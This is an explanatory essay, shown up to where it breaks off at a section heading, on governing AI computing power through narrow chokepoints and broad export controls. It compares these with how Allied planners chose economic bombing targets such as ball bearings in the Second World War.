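# Narrow Chokepoints and Broad Controls in the Governance of AI Computing Power

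## What counts as a narrow or a broad control on computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of hardware to carry out the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most advanced models need a great deal of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation behind notable training runs grew by a factor of about 350 million over thirteen years. A government can therefore limit or supervise advanced AI by controlling the hardware. A narrow control is a rule on one or a few physical items or suppliers, such as the machines that print chips. A broad control is a rule on many items, places, users or activities, and might cover who buys chips in any country, who rents them, who trains large models and who offers those models to the public.

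The case for a narrow control depends on finding a chokepoint, which here means a point in a supply chain that few suppliers hold, that many users need and that is slow to replace. Writers on export policy use the word more loosely. Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), complains that it has no clear definition and that some experts use it to mean a leading position. But a firm can lead a market even if its customers could switch to the runner-up within months, and banning the leader's sales would then hurt mainly the leader.

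### From lithography machine to rented chip

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Chip factories use those machines to make logic chips, which perform calculations. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with Samsung of South Korea a distant second. In 2020 TSMC had roughly 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer (smaller numbers mean newer technology), and Samsung had roughly 10 per cent, according to figures Sastry and colleagues collected. Production has spread a little since then. Triolo's 2026 essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* lists Japan alongside Taiwan and South Korea as a place where firms make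 logic chips. TSMC builds to its customers' designs, and one designer, Nvidia, held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor. HBM is made separately from the processor, by very few firms. According to Triolo, most memory of all kinds is produced in South Korea, Japan and China, with the Chinese production coming from South Korea's SK companies. The chip factory or a specialist assembly company then joins the memory to the logic die, a step called packaging. Nvidia's H100, for instance, combines one logic die with five HBM stacks, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

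The number of suppliers rises after packaging. Nvidia sells its own eight-chip server, and its partners sell others. Operators install the servers in data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Most AI developers rent computing power instead of owning data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental business outside China. Renting chips in this way, without owning or importing them, is called remote access.

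Most of these counts date from 2020 to 2023 and some will have changed, but they show clearly enough that the number of actors rises, falls and rises again along the chain. One company sells EUV machines and more make servers, but there are only three large cloud companies and a few dozen organisations that develop frontier models. At the end of the chain are millions of users.

### Four properties that make hardware governable

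Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power has four properties that the other ingredients of AI lack, at least in the same degree.

Governments can detect large concentrations of computing power. Amazon's cloud arm announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A load of that size needs permits, a grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph. But an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite photographs don't show which models run inside, so inspectors depend on the owner to report that.

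Computing power is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can easily make another. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed for this reason.

Computing power is also easier to quantify than talent. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates, while talent can only be estimated through crude measures such as citation counts.

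The last property is a concentrated supply chain. EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer who is cut off cannot expect a second seller to appear soon.

Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties. They rate a finished AI model high only on concentration, and low on how easily anyone can detect or measure it. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the four properties are less independent than the list suggests, since Sastry and colleagues credit concentration with strengthening the other three. If more countries learn to make advanced chips, the chips become harder to count and to withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty technical mechanisms, concludes that the period of concentrated manufacturing is already coming to an end. Even while manufacturing remains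 concentrated, controlling hardware is a poor way to address some dangers, because, as Sastry and colleagues concede, small, specialised models can pose serious risks while using little computation.

### Total processing performance

The US rules on chips identify which chips they cover mainly by a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, defines TPP in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

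TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the advertised speed. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Weighting by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

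For the H100 in its SXM version, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips zeros, and a footnote in an older datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts the speed without sparsity at half. BIS counts only the speed without it. The calculation is then short:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The calculation for 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the advertised speed doubles to 3,958 while the bit length halves. For 64-bit numbers, which much scientific computing uses, the H100's result is only 67 × 64 = 4,288. Exporters must use the highest value, so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

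The H100 scores 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a "performance density" (TPP per square millimetre of die) of at least 5.92, and the H100 scores 9.9 times that threshold. IFP is presumably using the lower threshold when it puts the chip at almost ten times the limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the lower threshold needs the density condition because 1,600 alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Changing a single number in a technical note can therefore make a chip control much wider or narrower without changing its stated purpose.

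TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 because both use the same logic die, but the H200 is better at inference (running a finished model) because it has six HBM stacks instead of five, all of a more advanced type. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) accounted for this when it opened case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, setting ceilings of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth and 21,000 on TPP.

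### From equipment to deployment

Controls on computing power range roughly from narrow to broad. At the narrow end, a government restricts chipmaking equipment. A rule on EUV machines, for example, has to bind only one seller. Rules on finished components are broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) covered both levels in a single December rule on manufacturing tools and HBM. A chip rule can apply to a few destinations or to all of them, but worldwide licensing is a much larger undertaking because the licensing office also has to consider sales to friendly countries. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced worldwide licensing in a rule on the global spread of large chip clusters, which also covered the most advanced AI models.

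Controls on remote access apply to services rather than goods. The usual proposal is that cloud companies verify who their large customers are, as banks do. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked in January 2025, called for such checks on foreign customers. Ansari calls the checks technically straightforward for any one company. They become harder when a customer splits its work among several companies or countries, because no single company or government can see all of it.

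Rules on training runs are broader than rules on rental, and they commonly apply only to runs above some number of computing operations. Rules on deployment, meaning every use of a finished model, are the broadest. Sastry and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every deployment. A single copy of a model runs on comparatively little hardware, and once the developer has published the model or a thief has taken it, copies can run anywhere.

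This ordering is useful but imperfect, because breadth can be measured in more than one way. Only tens of organisations train frontier models, so a training rule with a high threshold may bind fewer parties than a chip licence with worldwide reach.

### The dimensions of breadth

A control can be broad or narrow in the items it covers, the suppliers it binds, the destinations it applies to, the users it affects and the activities it regulates. It can also be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. For example, in the version of entry 3A090 of the US control list that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, three neighbouring paragraphs each applied to a different set of destinations.

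| Paragraph | Items | Destinations that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | The whole world |
| 3A090.b | Chips with TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Three groups of countries of concern, less any that also belonged to two groups of partners |
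| 3A090.c | HBM with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them |

Newcomers to the subject most easily overlook the number of suppliers a control covers. A control can apply to very few items and still need to cover every supplier. Suppose a buyer wants 5 per cent of world output, which is split 90 to 10 between TSMC and Samsung, as it was in 2020. If a government binds TSMC alone, the rule covers nine-tenths of the world's capacity, but the buyer can still place its whole order with Samsung while some of Samsung's other customers move to TSMC. This example assumes that the two firms' chips are interchangeable. In practice, a redesign takes time and money, so incomplete coverage has some value. But because the target of a control needs only a small share of supply, a small gap may be enough for it. ASML's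 position attracts so much attention from governments because, with one supplier, complete coverage requires persuading only one firm or one government.

Where there are several suppliers, covering all of them requires extensive legal rules. The United States uses its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Triolo notes that this rule brought Taiwan under the controls, while restrictions on end uses and on the work of American citizens and companies brought in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. BIS also leaves part of the checking to chip factories and assembly companies, which must presume that any advanced logic chip they want to ship is a controlled data-centre product. They can rebut the presumption with a statement from an approved designer or, if the packaging meets certain conditions, by attesting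 that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. The class of controlled chips stayed small, but more firms had paperwork to do. BIS expected the January 2025 rule that introduced this procedure to produce 375 extra licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions.

### "Small yard, high fence"

American officials describe the narrow ideal as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection of a small set of technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy this way in 2022. Sastry and colleagues partly accept this description because the controls concentrated on data-centre AI chips and left gaming chips alone.

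Baums, for the Stimson Center, objects that the controls of October 2022 were broad from the start, because they combined restrictions on specific items, end uses, end users and the activities of American persons and companies, and so covered the entire supply chain for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official summary, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), supports his facts. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, certain manufacturing items, and transactions for two end uses, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. Baums's description and that of Sastry and colleagues can both be right, because Sastry and colleagues consider only the class of chips, while Baums also considers users and activities.

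Even judged only by the items it covered, the "small yard" was not especially small. Triolo points out that the 2022 rules set the bar for "advanced" logic manufacturing at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading firms had already moved to 7 and 5. This may be partly because Sullivan had also dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead, and wanted as large a lead as possible. The new aim gives a government a reason to keep restricting older generations of technology that it could have let go under the old one, so it is hard to see how the yard could stay small.

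### Denying a rival and binding everyone

How broad a control needs to be also depends on its purpose. The October 2022 rules were meant to deny one country some of the computing power it would otherwise have. Another possible purpose is to enforce a universal rule, for example that nobody, at home or abroad, trains a model above a certain size without safety tests. Sastry and colleagues draw a related distinction between allocation, which changes who has AI capabilities, and enforcement, which makes actors comply with a norm.

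Denial tolerates leaks better than a universal rule does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country wants a million chips and smugglers bring it 200,000. A control meant to deny it chips has still removed 80 per cent of the supply, which may be a considerable success. But if the control is a universal rule against untested training runs that need 100,000 chips or more, the smuggled chips are enough for two forbidden runs at once, and the rule has failed. A universal rule must also bind the government's own companies, which denial does not restrict, and it needs some way to check what chips are doing as well as where they are. International proposals for such rules, some modelled on the nuclear inspection system, depend on technical tools that Ansari finds do not yet exist in usable form. For instance, a counter inside the chip that records its operations would need 18 months to 4 years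 of development and about 4 more years to spread widely.

Denying a country foreign chips may also make a universal rule harder to enforce later, because it gives that country a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Each new supply chain leaves fewer chokepoints through which anyone could enforce a common standard. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that the October 2022 controls sped up China's drive for independence in chips, and also the reply that China had set out on that course long before then.

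## How wartime planners chose economic targets

Between 1942 and 1944 British and American air planners disagreed about how to damage Germany's war economy with a limited number of bombers. Some wanted to bomb cities, some wanted to bomb the largest plants in many industries, and others wanted to cripple one industry at a time. Their reasoning also bears on export controls on chips. Although export controls stop suppliers from selling and bombing destroys them, in both cases the target country lives off its stocks, looks for other sources and decides which users go short. Interest in such precedents is growing in Washington. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, called for an American doctrine of economic pressure that draws on past cases.

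### Cities, large plants or a single industry

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) bombers mostly attacked whole cities at night, a practice called area bombing, partly because they could not expect to hit a chosen factory. In early 1942, less than a quarter of British bombs landed within three miles of the target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* (2010).

There was also an economic argument for bombing cities. *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, quotes a July 1939 Air Ministry paper on the subject. According to the paper, industry had "vital spots", but the enemy would probably guard them well, and many factories could often make the same essential commodity by several processes. A raid on an industrial city would hit many of these factories at once. By 1943 supporters of area bombing were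 also making the political argument that ruining enough cities would break German morale and end the war, as they believed a collapse of morale had done in 1918.

A handbook by a British civilian attached to the Air Ministry recommended bombing the largest plants in a variety of industries. W. W. Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, recalls that it offered no formal rationale. A hypothetical example shows the weakness of this approach. Suppose there are ten industries with ten equal plants each, every industry can lose 30 per cent of its output before the war effort suffers, and the bombers can destroy ten plants. Destroying one plant in each industry would cut output by only 10 per cent across the board, too little to affect the war effort, while destroying all ten plants in one industry would stop its production entirely.

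Rostow belonged to the Economic Objectives Unit, a small group of American civilians, mostly economists, who began work in London in September 1942. Most came from the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. They advised the American bomber force through its chief planner, Colonel Richard Hughes. Hughes first had them study individual factories, and they visited similar British plants to learn which buildings mattered most and how soon a bombed plant might recover. They wrote 285 of these factory reports over about eighteen months.

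General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, set up a second group in Washington in December 1942, the Committee of Operations Analysts. Its members included a banker, a lawyer, a historian and an economist as well as officers. The committee commissioned studies of nineteen German industries and reported in March 1943. It concluded that destroying about sixty targets and keeping them out of action would gravely impair the Axis war effort in Europe and might paralyse it.

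The London unit opposed area bombing mainly by disputing the history used to justify it. After studying official German papers on 1918, its members concluded that Germany's commanders had given up because they saw they were beaten in the field and would run out of men and materials. Rostow predicted in a November 1943 memorandum, quoted in his *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, that the next collapse would also come "from the top". The unit also cited Hamburg, where the raids had been about as successful as such raids could be, yet Germany had coped.

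This was a good answer to the claim that city raids would bring a sudden collapse, but a weaker one to the claim that they wore Germany down, which Rostow's memorandum accepted. American precision bombing was also less precise than its name suggests. Rostow admits that the heavy bombers dropped their loads in a pattern larger than most factories, so the detailed work on individual buildings seldom changed where the bombs fell.

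### The rules of January 1943

By early January 1943 the unit and Hughes had agreed on a set of rules for choosing targets. In Rostow's order, they were:

1. State a military aim and tie it to a date. A general wish to weaken the enemy's economy or upset its politics did not count. The aim in 1943 was to make an invasion of western Europe possible, and in May the Allied chiefs of staff set 1 May 1944 as the target date.

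2. Compare the damage to the enemy with the cost to the attacker.

3. Allow for the enemy's power to divert the loss. A resourceful economy can take scarce goods away from civilians and give them to the army.

4. Choose the fewest targets whose destruction would achieve the aim.

5. Go on attacking those targets so that they stay crippled. Some of the committee's advisers thought that Germany might repair its fighter assembly plants within a month, in which case the bombers would have to return at least twice.

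To apply the second rule, the planners had to estimate how many bombers each target would require. *Plan for the Build-up and Employment of the Bomber Offensive* (1943), written by Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in Britain, based its estimates on twelve successful raids earlier that year. About 100 bombers could wreck the area within 1,000 feet of an aiming point, so the planners worked out how many circles of that size would cover each target and multiplied by 100.

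Under the fourth and fifth rules, success depends on reaching a threshold. General Ira Eaker, who commanded the Eighth Air Force, warned in his covering letter that three-quarters of the bombers he requested would achieve less than half the result. He gave no calculation, but spare capacity could produce this pattern, because the first damage would remove only capacity the enemy could do without.

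The committee in Washington worked from seven similar questions. It asked what Germany needed at a minimum, how much it could produce at most, and how much of the gap stocks and substitutes would fill. It also asked where the plants were, how well they would withstand bombing, how long their loss would take to affect the front, and how large a force the attack required. Arnold had also asked by what date bombing would make an invasion possible. The committee declined to give a date because it could not forecast the number of bombers and the Eighth Air Force had too little experience to extrapolate from.

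### Cushion and depth

An essential industry can still be a poor target if it has a large cushion or great depth, to use the London unit's terms. The cushion is everything that absorbs a loss of supply before important uses suffer, including stocks, spare capacity and inessential consumption. Depth is the number of production steps, and so the time, between the input under attack and the weapon at the front.

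Railways had much more capacity than the war effort needed. When air analysts asked American railway experts how much capacity the United States could lose, the experts replied that the system was already strained and any reduction would be serious. They had assumed that the war required all the traffic the railways carried. After further study, the analysts estimated that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harm to the war effort, and that Germany could lose 31 per cent. The committee thought that Germany could also lose half of its steel plants with little military effect for a year.

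Machine tools show the problem of depth, because several steps separate them from the battlefield. A lathe factory equips other factories, which make parts for weapons. If the lathe factory is destroyed, the lathes already in use keep working, so the loss takes a long time to affect weapons production. That delay gives the enemy time to adjust, and the effect may never reach the front. The committee estimated that destroying twelve plants would cut Germany's capacity to replace machine tools by 40 per cent, but it ranked the industry only twelfth on its list.

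Attacking earlier in the production chain can cause longer disruption, as the argument over fighter aircraft shows. If engine plants were bombed, Germany could still complete more than 500 fighters with engines it already had, because a new engine took between a month and six weeks to become part of a finished aeroplane. But the committee believed that an engine plant would need six months or more to recover, far longer than an assembly plant. It still gave assembly plants priority, largely because it expected quicker results from bombing them. Rostow's unit thought engines were the better target in principle, but too many of the engine plants were around Berlin, which the bombers could not expect to reach until late in the year.

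Such rankings depend on estimates, and some of the committee's were bad. It assumed that German industry worked much like American industry, but German manufacturers kept their machine tools for decades and had built up a larger reserve than the committee supposed. With electricity it made the opposite mistake and underestimated Germany's vulnerability. The committee's own *History of the Organization* (1944) records that an early ranking put electric power in the top class. The final report left it out of the priorities, on the theory that regional networks pooled their supply and no industry relied on a single power station. The Germans, however, worried constantly that the Allies would discover how vulnerable their power supply was. The official history concludes that the committee's list came no closer to the findings of the post-war bombing survey than earlier, cruder lists had. It blames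 missing information more than the method, which seems fair, though the method was of limited use without that information.

### Stocks, losses and delay

In March 1943 the London unit proposed treating each type of weapon as a pool, filled by production and repair and drained by losses. A report the following month, on how long before the invasion the bombing should start, gave figures for these pools. Rostow reproduces the figures, in which "turnover time" is the number in service divided by monthly losses.

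| Weapon | In service | Made each month | Lost each month | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 550 | 4 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

These estimates were accurate only to the order of magnitude. The fighter figures, at least, roughly match those of the Eighth Air Force, which put German strength at 1,704 fighters and losses at 655 a month.

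The report estimated that if Germany stopped producing ball bearings entirely, its fighter strength would halve after 5 months and its tank strength after 9. The passage that Rostow quotes contains no formula, but one is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that bearing production stops today. For some months, the cushion, factories go on delivering weapons from stocks of bearings and half-finished goods, and the number in service stays level. After that nothing replaces the monthly losses. The time needed to remove a given fraction of the weapons is then that fraction of the stock divided by the losses per month, which gives:

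delay = cushion + (fraction to be removed × stock ÷ monthly losses)

For fighters, half of 2,000 divided by 650 is about 1.5 months, which leaves a cushion of about 3.5 months when subtracted from the report's 5. For tanks, 5,000 divided by 1,000 is 5 months, and subtracting that from 9 months leaves 4. Both results fit Rostow's remark that the report allowed for several months' supply in stock and in the pipeline. The difference of about half a month between them may be due to rounding.

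With a cushion of 4 months, halving the submarine fleet would take 4 + 150 ÷ 6, or 29 months. This is an underestimate, because the fleet would have kept growing until the cushion ran out. For an invasion on 1 May 1944, bearing production would have had to end by December 1943 to halve the fighters in time and by August 1943 to halve the tanks. For submarines, it would have had to end before the report was written. The report therefore advised starting as long before the invasion as possible.

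The formula assumes that production stops completely and that losses stay constant. If some production survives, the pool shrinks each month only by losses minus that production. With a quarter of fighter production intact, Germany would lose a net of about 490 fighters a month, and the second part of the delay would rise from 1.5 months to about 2. Commanders short of aircraft may also fly less and lose fewer. The report called its assumptions optimistic.

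The unit used the same arithmetic when it advised cutting the production of weapons that wear out fast and increasing the losses of durable ones. Stopping production can't shrink a force faster than the rate at which it is already losing weapons. That rate was about a third of the force each month for fighters, so an attack on the factories could have a large effect, but it was only 2 per cent for submarines. The committee agreed that even the loss of every submarine yard would not reduce the operating fleet for about a year, whereas each extra submarine sunk at sea reduced it at once. Closing the yards would still have prevented Germany from adding a net 16 boats a month, which would matter in a long war. But an invasion was due in a year, so the unit wanted the yards removed from the target list or moved well down it. They stayed near the top of the official plan, probably because the Atlantic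 shipping crisis had peaked that spring.

### Why the planners chose ball bearings

German single-engine fighters were the top target for Allied bombers in 1943 because they were shooting down the bombers, and the Allies could not bomb other industries effectively until they had weakened the German fighter force. For the attack on German armaments as a whole, Rostow's unit compared bearings with oil, synthetic rubber, copper, aluminium, textiles, steel, heavy engineering, grinding wheels and several others.

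Bearings were an attractive target because nearly all fast-moving machinery needs them and their production was highly concentrated. A shortage would disrupt the production of tanks, aircraft, guns and engines. The town of Schweinfurt alone made about half of the Axis supply, and the Eighth Air Force calculated that destroying all its chosen targets would eliminate 76 per cent of the Axis supply. The attack also required few bombers for an industry on which so much else depended. The targets, in six places, came to nine of the 1,000-foot circles, which required 900 bombers. The planners expected a third of their missions to fail, which raises the number to about 1,350, not counting repeat attacks.

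Grinding wheels also looked promising, because factories use them up quickly and have no substitute. The committee ranked them fourth, but Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare objected that too many plants made them and that Germany probably held considerable stocks. The final list did not include grinding wheels.

The two groups of analysts agreed that bearings were a good target but disagreed about how soon an attack would affect Germany. The committee in Washington believed that stockpiling bearings was impractical, that Germany had not done it, and that an attack would begin to have effects within one month. The London unit's report implied that front-line strength would not begin to fall for three or four months. The case for attacking bearings depended heavily on the length of this delay, which the raids would soon test.

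Germany could also divert the remaining bearings to the weapons it needed most. The London planners thought it would almost certainly supply fighter factories first, especially as direct attacks on those factories would reduce the number of bearings they needed. The planners therefore expected the shortage to hurt other weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the report's estimate that fighter strength would halve in 5 months, which makes sense only as the fastest possible case. According to Rostow, many in the air forces missed the distinction between fighters and ball bearings and spoke of them as if they were one target.

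### Why oil and transport had to wait

The directive that Allied leaders issued at Casablanca in January 1943 ranked transport third and oil fourth among bombing priorities. The planners in London agreed to drop both from immediate consideration because together they involved hundreds of targets and the Eighth Air Force was small. In early 1943 it had about 235 heavy bombers in Britain and sent an average of 86 on a raid. It considered 300 the minimum for a raid deep into Germany, and it needed at least 800 in Britain to send that many.

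The decision on oil was less clear. The committee ranked it third and recognised that German supplies were tight, but thought that idle refineries would make up for the first losses. Oil was also harder to attack because of where the refineries were. Those at Ploesti in Romania processed 35 per cent of the refined oil available to the Axis, and only bombers based in the Mediterranean could reach them. The plan's ten oil sites within reach of Britain covered 17 circles, nearly twice as many as bearings, while the synthetic oil plants in Germany processed only 13 per cent of the supply. The official plan therefore kept oil on its list on condition that the attack on Ploesti went ahead.

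Transport fitted the rules less well. The committee found no railway target whose loss would be decisive, and it expected the Germans to repair or route around scattered damage quickly. An attack would also have had to destroy nearly a third of the network before it had any military effect.

Both judgements could change, because the number of targets an air force can attack depends on its strength. In late February 1944, after a week of heavy raids on the German aircraft industry, Rostow's unit drafted a plan to bomb oil. The unit counted 23 synthetic plants and 31 refineries that produced over 90 per cent of Axis output. Until then, that had seemed too many to attack, but the American force had grown and the German fighters had weakened. The difficulty was now timing, because Germany had enough finished fuel for several months of operations and the invasion was about three months away. On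 25 March General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose to bomb French and Belgian railways first, because nobody could guarantee that attacks on oil would affect German strength in the west within thirty days of the landings.

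## What happened when bearings and oil were bombed

The Eighth Air Force first tested the bearings plan on 17 August 1943. It sent almost 400 bombers deep into Germany, some to the bearing plants at Schweinfurt and the rest to the Messerschmitt aircraft factories at Regensburg, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*. Much of what historians know about the results comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). The US government set up the Survey in late 1944, and its staff followed the armies into Germany to inspect plants, collect records and question officials.

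### The Schweinfurt raids

The force that attacked Schweinfurt in August lost 36 of its 200 bombers. The plants around the town made about half of Germany's bearings, and in September their output was 35 per cent of its pre-raid level. If the other German plants kept up their production, the country had lost a little under a third of its supply (0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325).

The bombers returned on 14 October and again damaged the plants severely. The Survey counts 228 bombers, with 62 lost and 138 damaged. Air University's *'Black Thursday'* counts 291, with 60 shot down and 17 fit only for scrap. The higher total probably includes bombers that turned back before the target. On either count, the Eighth Air Force lost more than a quarter of the bombers. It could not sustain losses at that rate, so it suspended deep raids without fighter escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

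During the pause, Germany appointed a commissioner with unlimited priority in requisitioning men and materials, and began to disperse the industry. The bombs had wrecked the buildings far more than the machine tools inside, which made repair easier. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing where they could, and manufacturers drew on substantial stocks. More raids followed in 1944, but by that autumn bearing output had returned to its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

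John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, was a little more cautious, recalling in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) that the raids "raised no enduring difficulty" for the Germans. Both statements allow for a few bad months. The Survey's summary gives no output figures between September 1943 and the following autumn, and a shortage that factories worked around would not show up in the number of finished weapons.

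The stocks are evidence against the Washington committee's forecast that Germany would feel the loss within a month. The London unit's estimate of a cushion of about 3.5 months was closer, but it assumed that production stopped completely. If only about a third of the supply were missing, the same stock would last nearly 11 months (3.5 ÷ 0.325). With Schweinfurt shut altogether, it would still last seven months. These figures overstate how long the stock would last, because the London estimate also counted half-finished weapons, which would not last proportionally longer under a partial loss. Still, Germany could plausibly have lost a large part of its bearing production for much of a year without running out.

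### Olson's explanation

Stocks only postpone a shortage, but Germany also found ways to need fewer ball bearings. *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson* (Harrison, 2022) recounts that the American economist Mançur Olson made this central to his explanation in a 1962 article. Olson argued that Germany had been using a high proportion of its ball bearings where plain bearings would have done. (A plain bearing is a smooth sleeve in which a shaft turns, without balls or rollers.) Once ball bearings became scarce, manufacturers switched to plain bearings for those uses and kept ball bearings for the far fewer that needed them. Meanwhile, Germany moved labour and capital from other work to rebuild bearing production in safer places. It had to give up other things to do all this, but they mattered less to the German government than weapons did.

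Olson also drew on the case to criticise the models that economists used to choose targets, particularly Wassily Leontief's input-output framework. An input-output model records how much of each input an industry uses per unit of output and treats that ratio as fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory uses 100 ball bearings in every tank and receives 10,000 a month, so it builds 100 tanks. If bombing removes a third of the bearings, about 6,700 remain, and the model predicts 67 tanks. But if plain bearings will serve in 40 of the 100 places, each tank needs only 60 ball bearings, and the remaining supply is enough for 111 tanks, more than before the raid. The model predicts a large loss only because its fixed ratios exclude such substitution.

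The size of the loss still matters. The Eighth Air Force had hoped to eliminate 76 per cent of the Axis supply, and a loss that large would leave the same factory with 2,400 bearings, enough for 40 tanks even after the redesign. Olson accepted that substitution had limits. He thought attacks on a supply chain were ineffective mainly when the economy was wealthy, so that any commodity had many inessential uses, and when the attacker interrupted only part of the supply. Harrison puts no figure on the "high proportion" of bearings that Germany could spare, so we don't know how much more destruction would have been enough.

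In a 1963 book on British food supplies, Olson extended the argument to the idea of an essential good. He wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". People need food to live, but a rich country also eats much of it for pleasure. When supplies fall, it gives up those meals first, and they are worth no more to it than anything else it could buy for the same money. Food is therefore no more essential than other goods at the margin, meaning for the next unit gained or lost, though further losses would cut into more valuable uses.

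Calorie consumption per person in Britain stayed nearly constant throughout the Second World War, even though the country had relied on foreign sources for nearly two-thirds of its calories. Before the war, it had imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months. After a dip at the end of 1939, food stocks never fell below their pre-war level, and in 1942 death rates among children and adult civilians were lower than in 1939.

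British farmers replaced part of the lost imports. The economic historians Broadberry and Harrison (2025) argue in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work* that Britain could expand farming quickly because it was so industrialised, which left marginal land and workers that could return to agriculture. Its merchant fleet was also exceptionally large and had carried many inessential goods in peacetime, so under strict controls a much smaller fleet could bring in what the country needed. The government rationed "luxury" foods but never bread or potatoes, the main sources of calories. Some countries that had entered the war nearly self-sufficient fed their people worse, either because they were poorer or because their internal markets worked badly. However, Britain's navy was fighting to protect the convoys and half of the imports still arrived, so its experience does not show how long it could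 have lasted with none.

### Would more raids have worked?

A rival explanation for the failure at Schweinfurt is that the Allies stopped too soon. The Survey gives this some support, concluding from the attacks on bearings and aircraft that knocking out a single industry with the weapons of 1943 and early 1944 required continuous attacks. The synthetic rubber plant at Hüls recovered similarly after one raid in June 1943. It closed for a month, was back to 72 per cent of its output after three months and reached full production after seven.

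A German witness, whose interrogation is reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), also thought that bearings could have been a decisive target. He said that bombing alone could have brought about Germany's surrender and that attacks on the chemical industry would have sufficed, and he named bearings and power stations as further targets of the same kind. The witness may have been Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who knew German industry as well as almost anyone. But he was describing what a full campaign might have achieved, so his testimony doesn't show that a few more raids in the autumn of 1943 would have been enough.

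The Allies also probably could not have made those raids. At the October loss rate of 27 per cent, three raids in a row would have left only 39 per cent of the original bombers. The RAF could have attacked at night, as the Air Ministry wanted, but Arthur Harris, who commanded its bombers, was adamantly opposed, according to Correll in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Heavier attacks did not stop the aircraft industry either. In the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants, and over the following weeks the Allies hit every known plant in Germany. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and 39,807 in the whole year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The industry had spare capacity, especially for airframes. A special staff put idle machines to work and split production among small workshops, though this may have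 reduced quality and the supply of spare parts. The Allies then moved on to other targets, so this case does not show what a year of such raids would have done.

Olson's explanation and this rival one can both be true. Substitution reduced the number of bearings Germany needed, while the pause let it rebuild the plants it had lost. More raids could have prevented the rebuilding but not the substitution.

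### Synthetic oil in 1944

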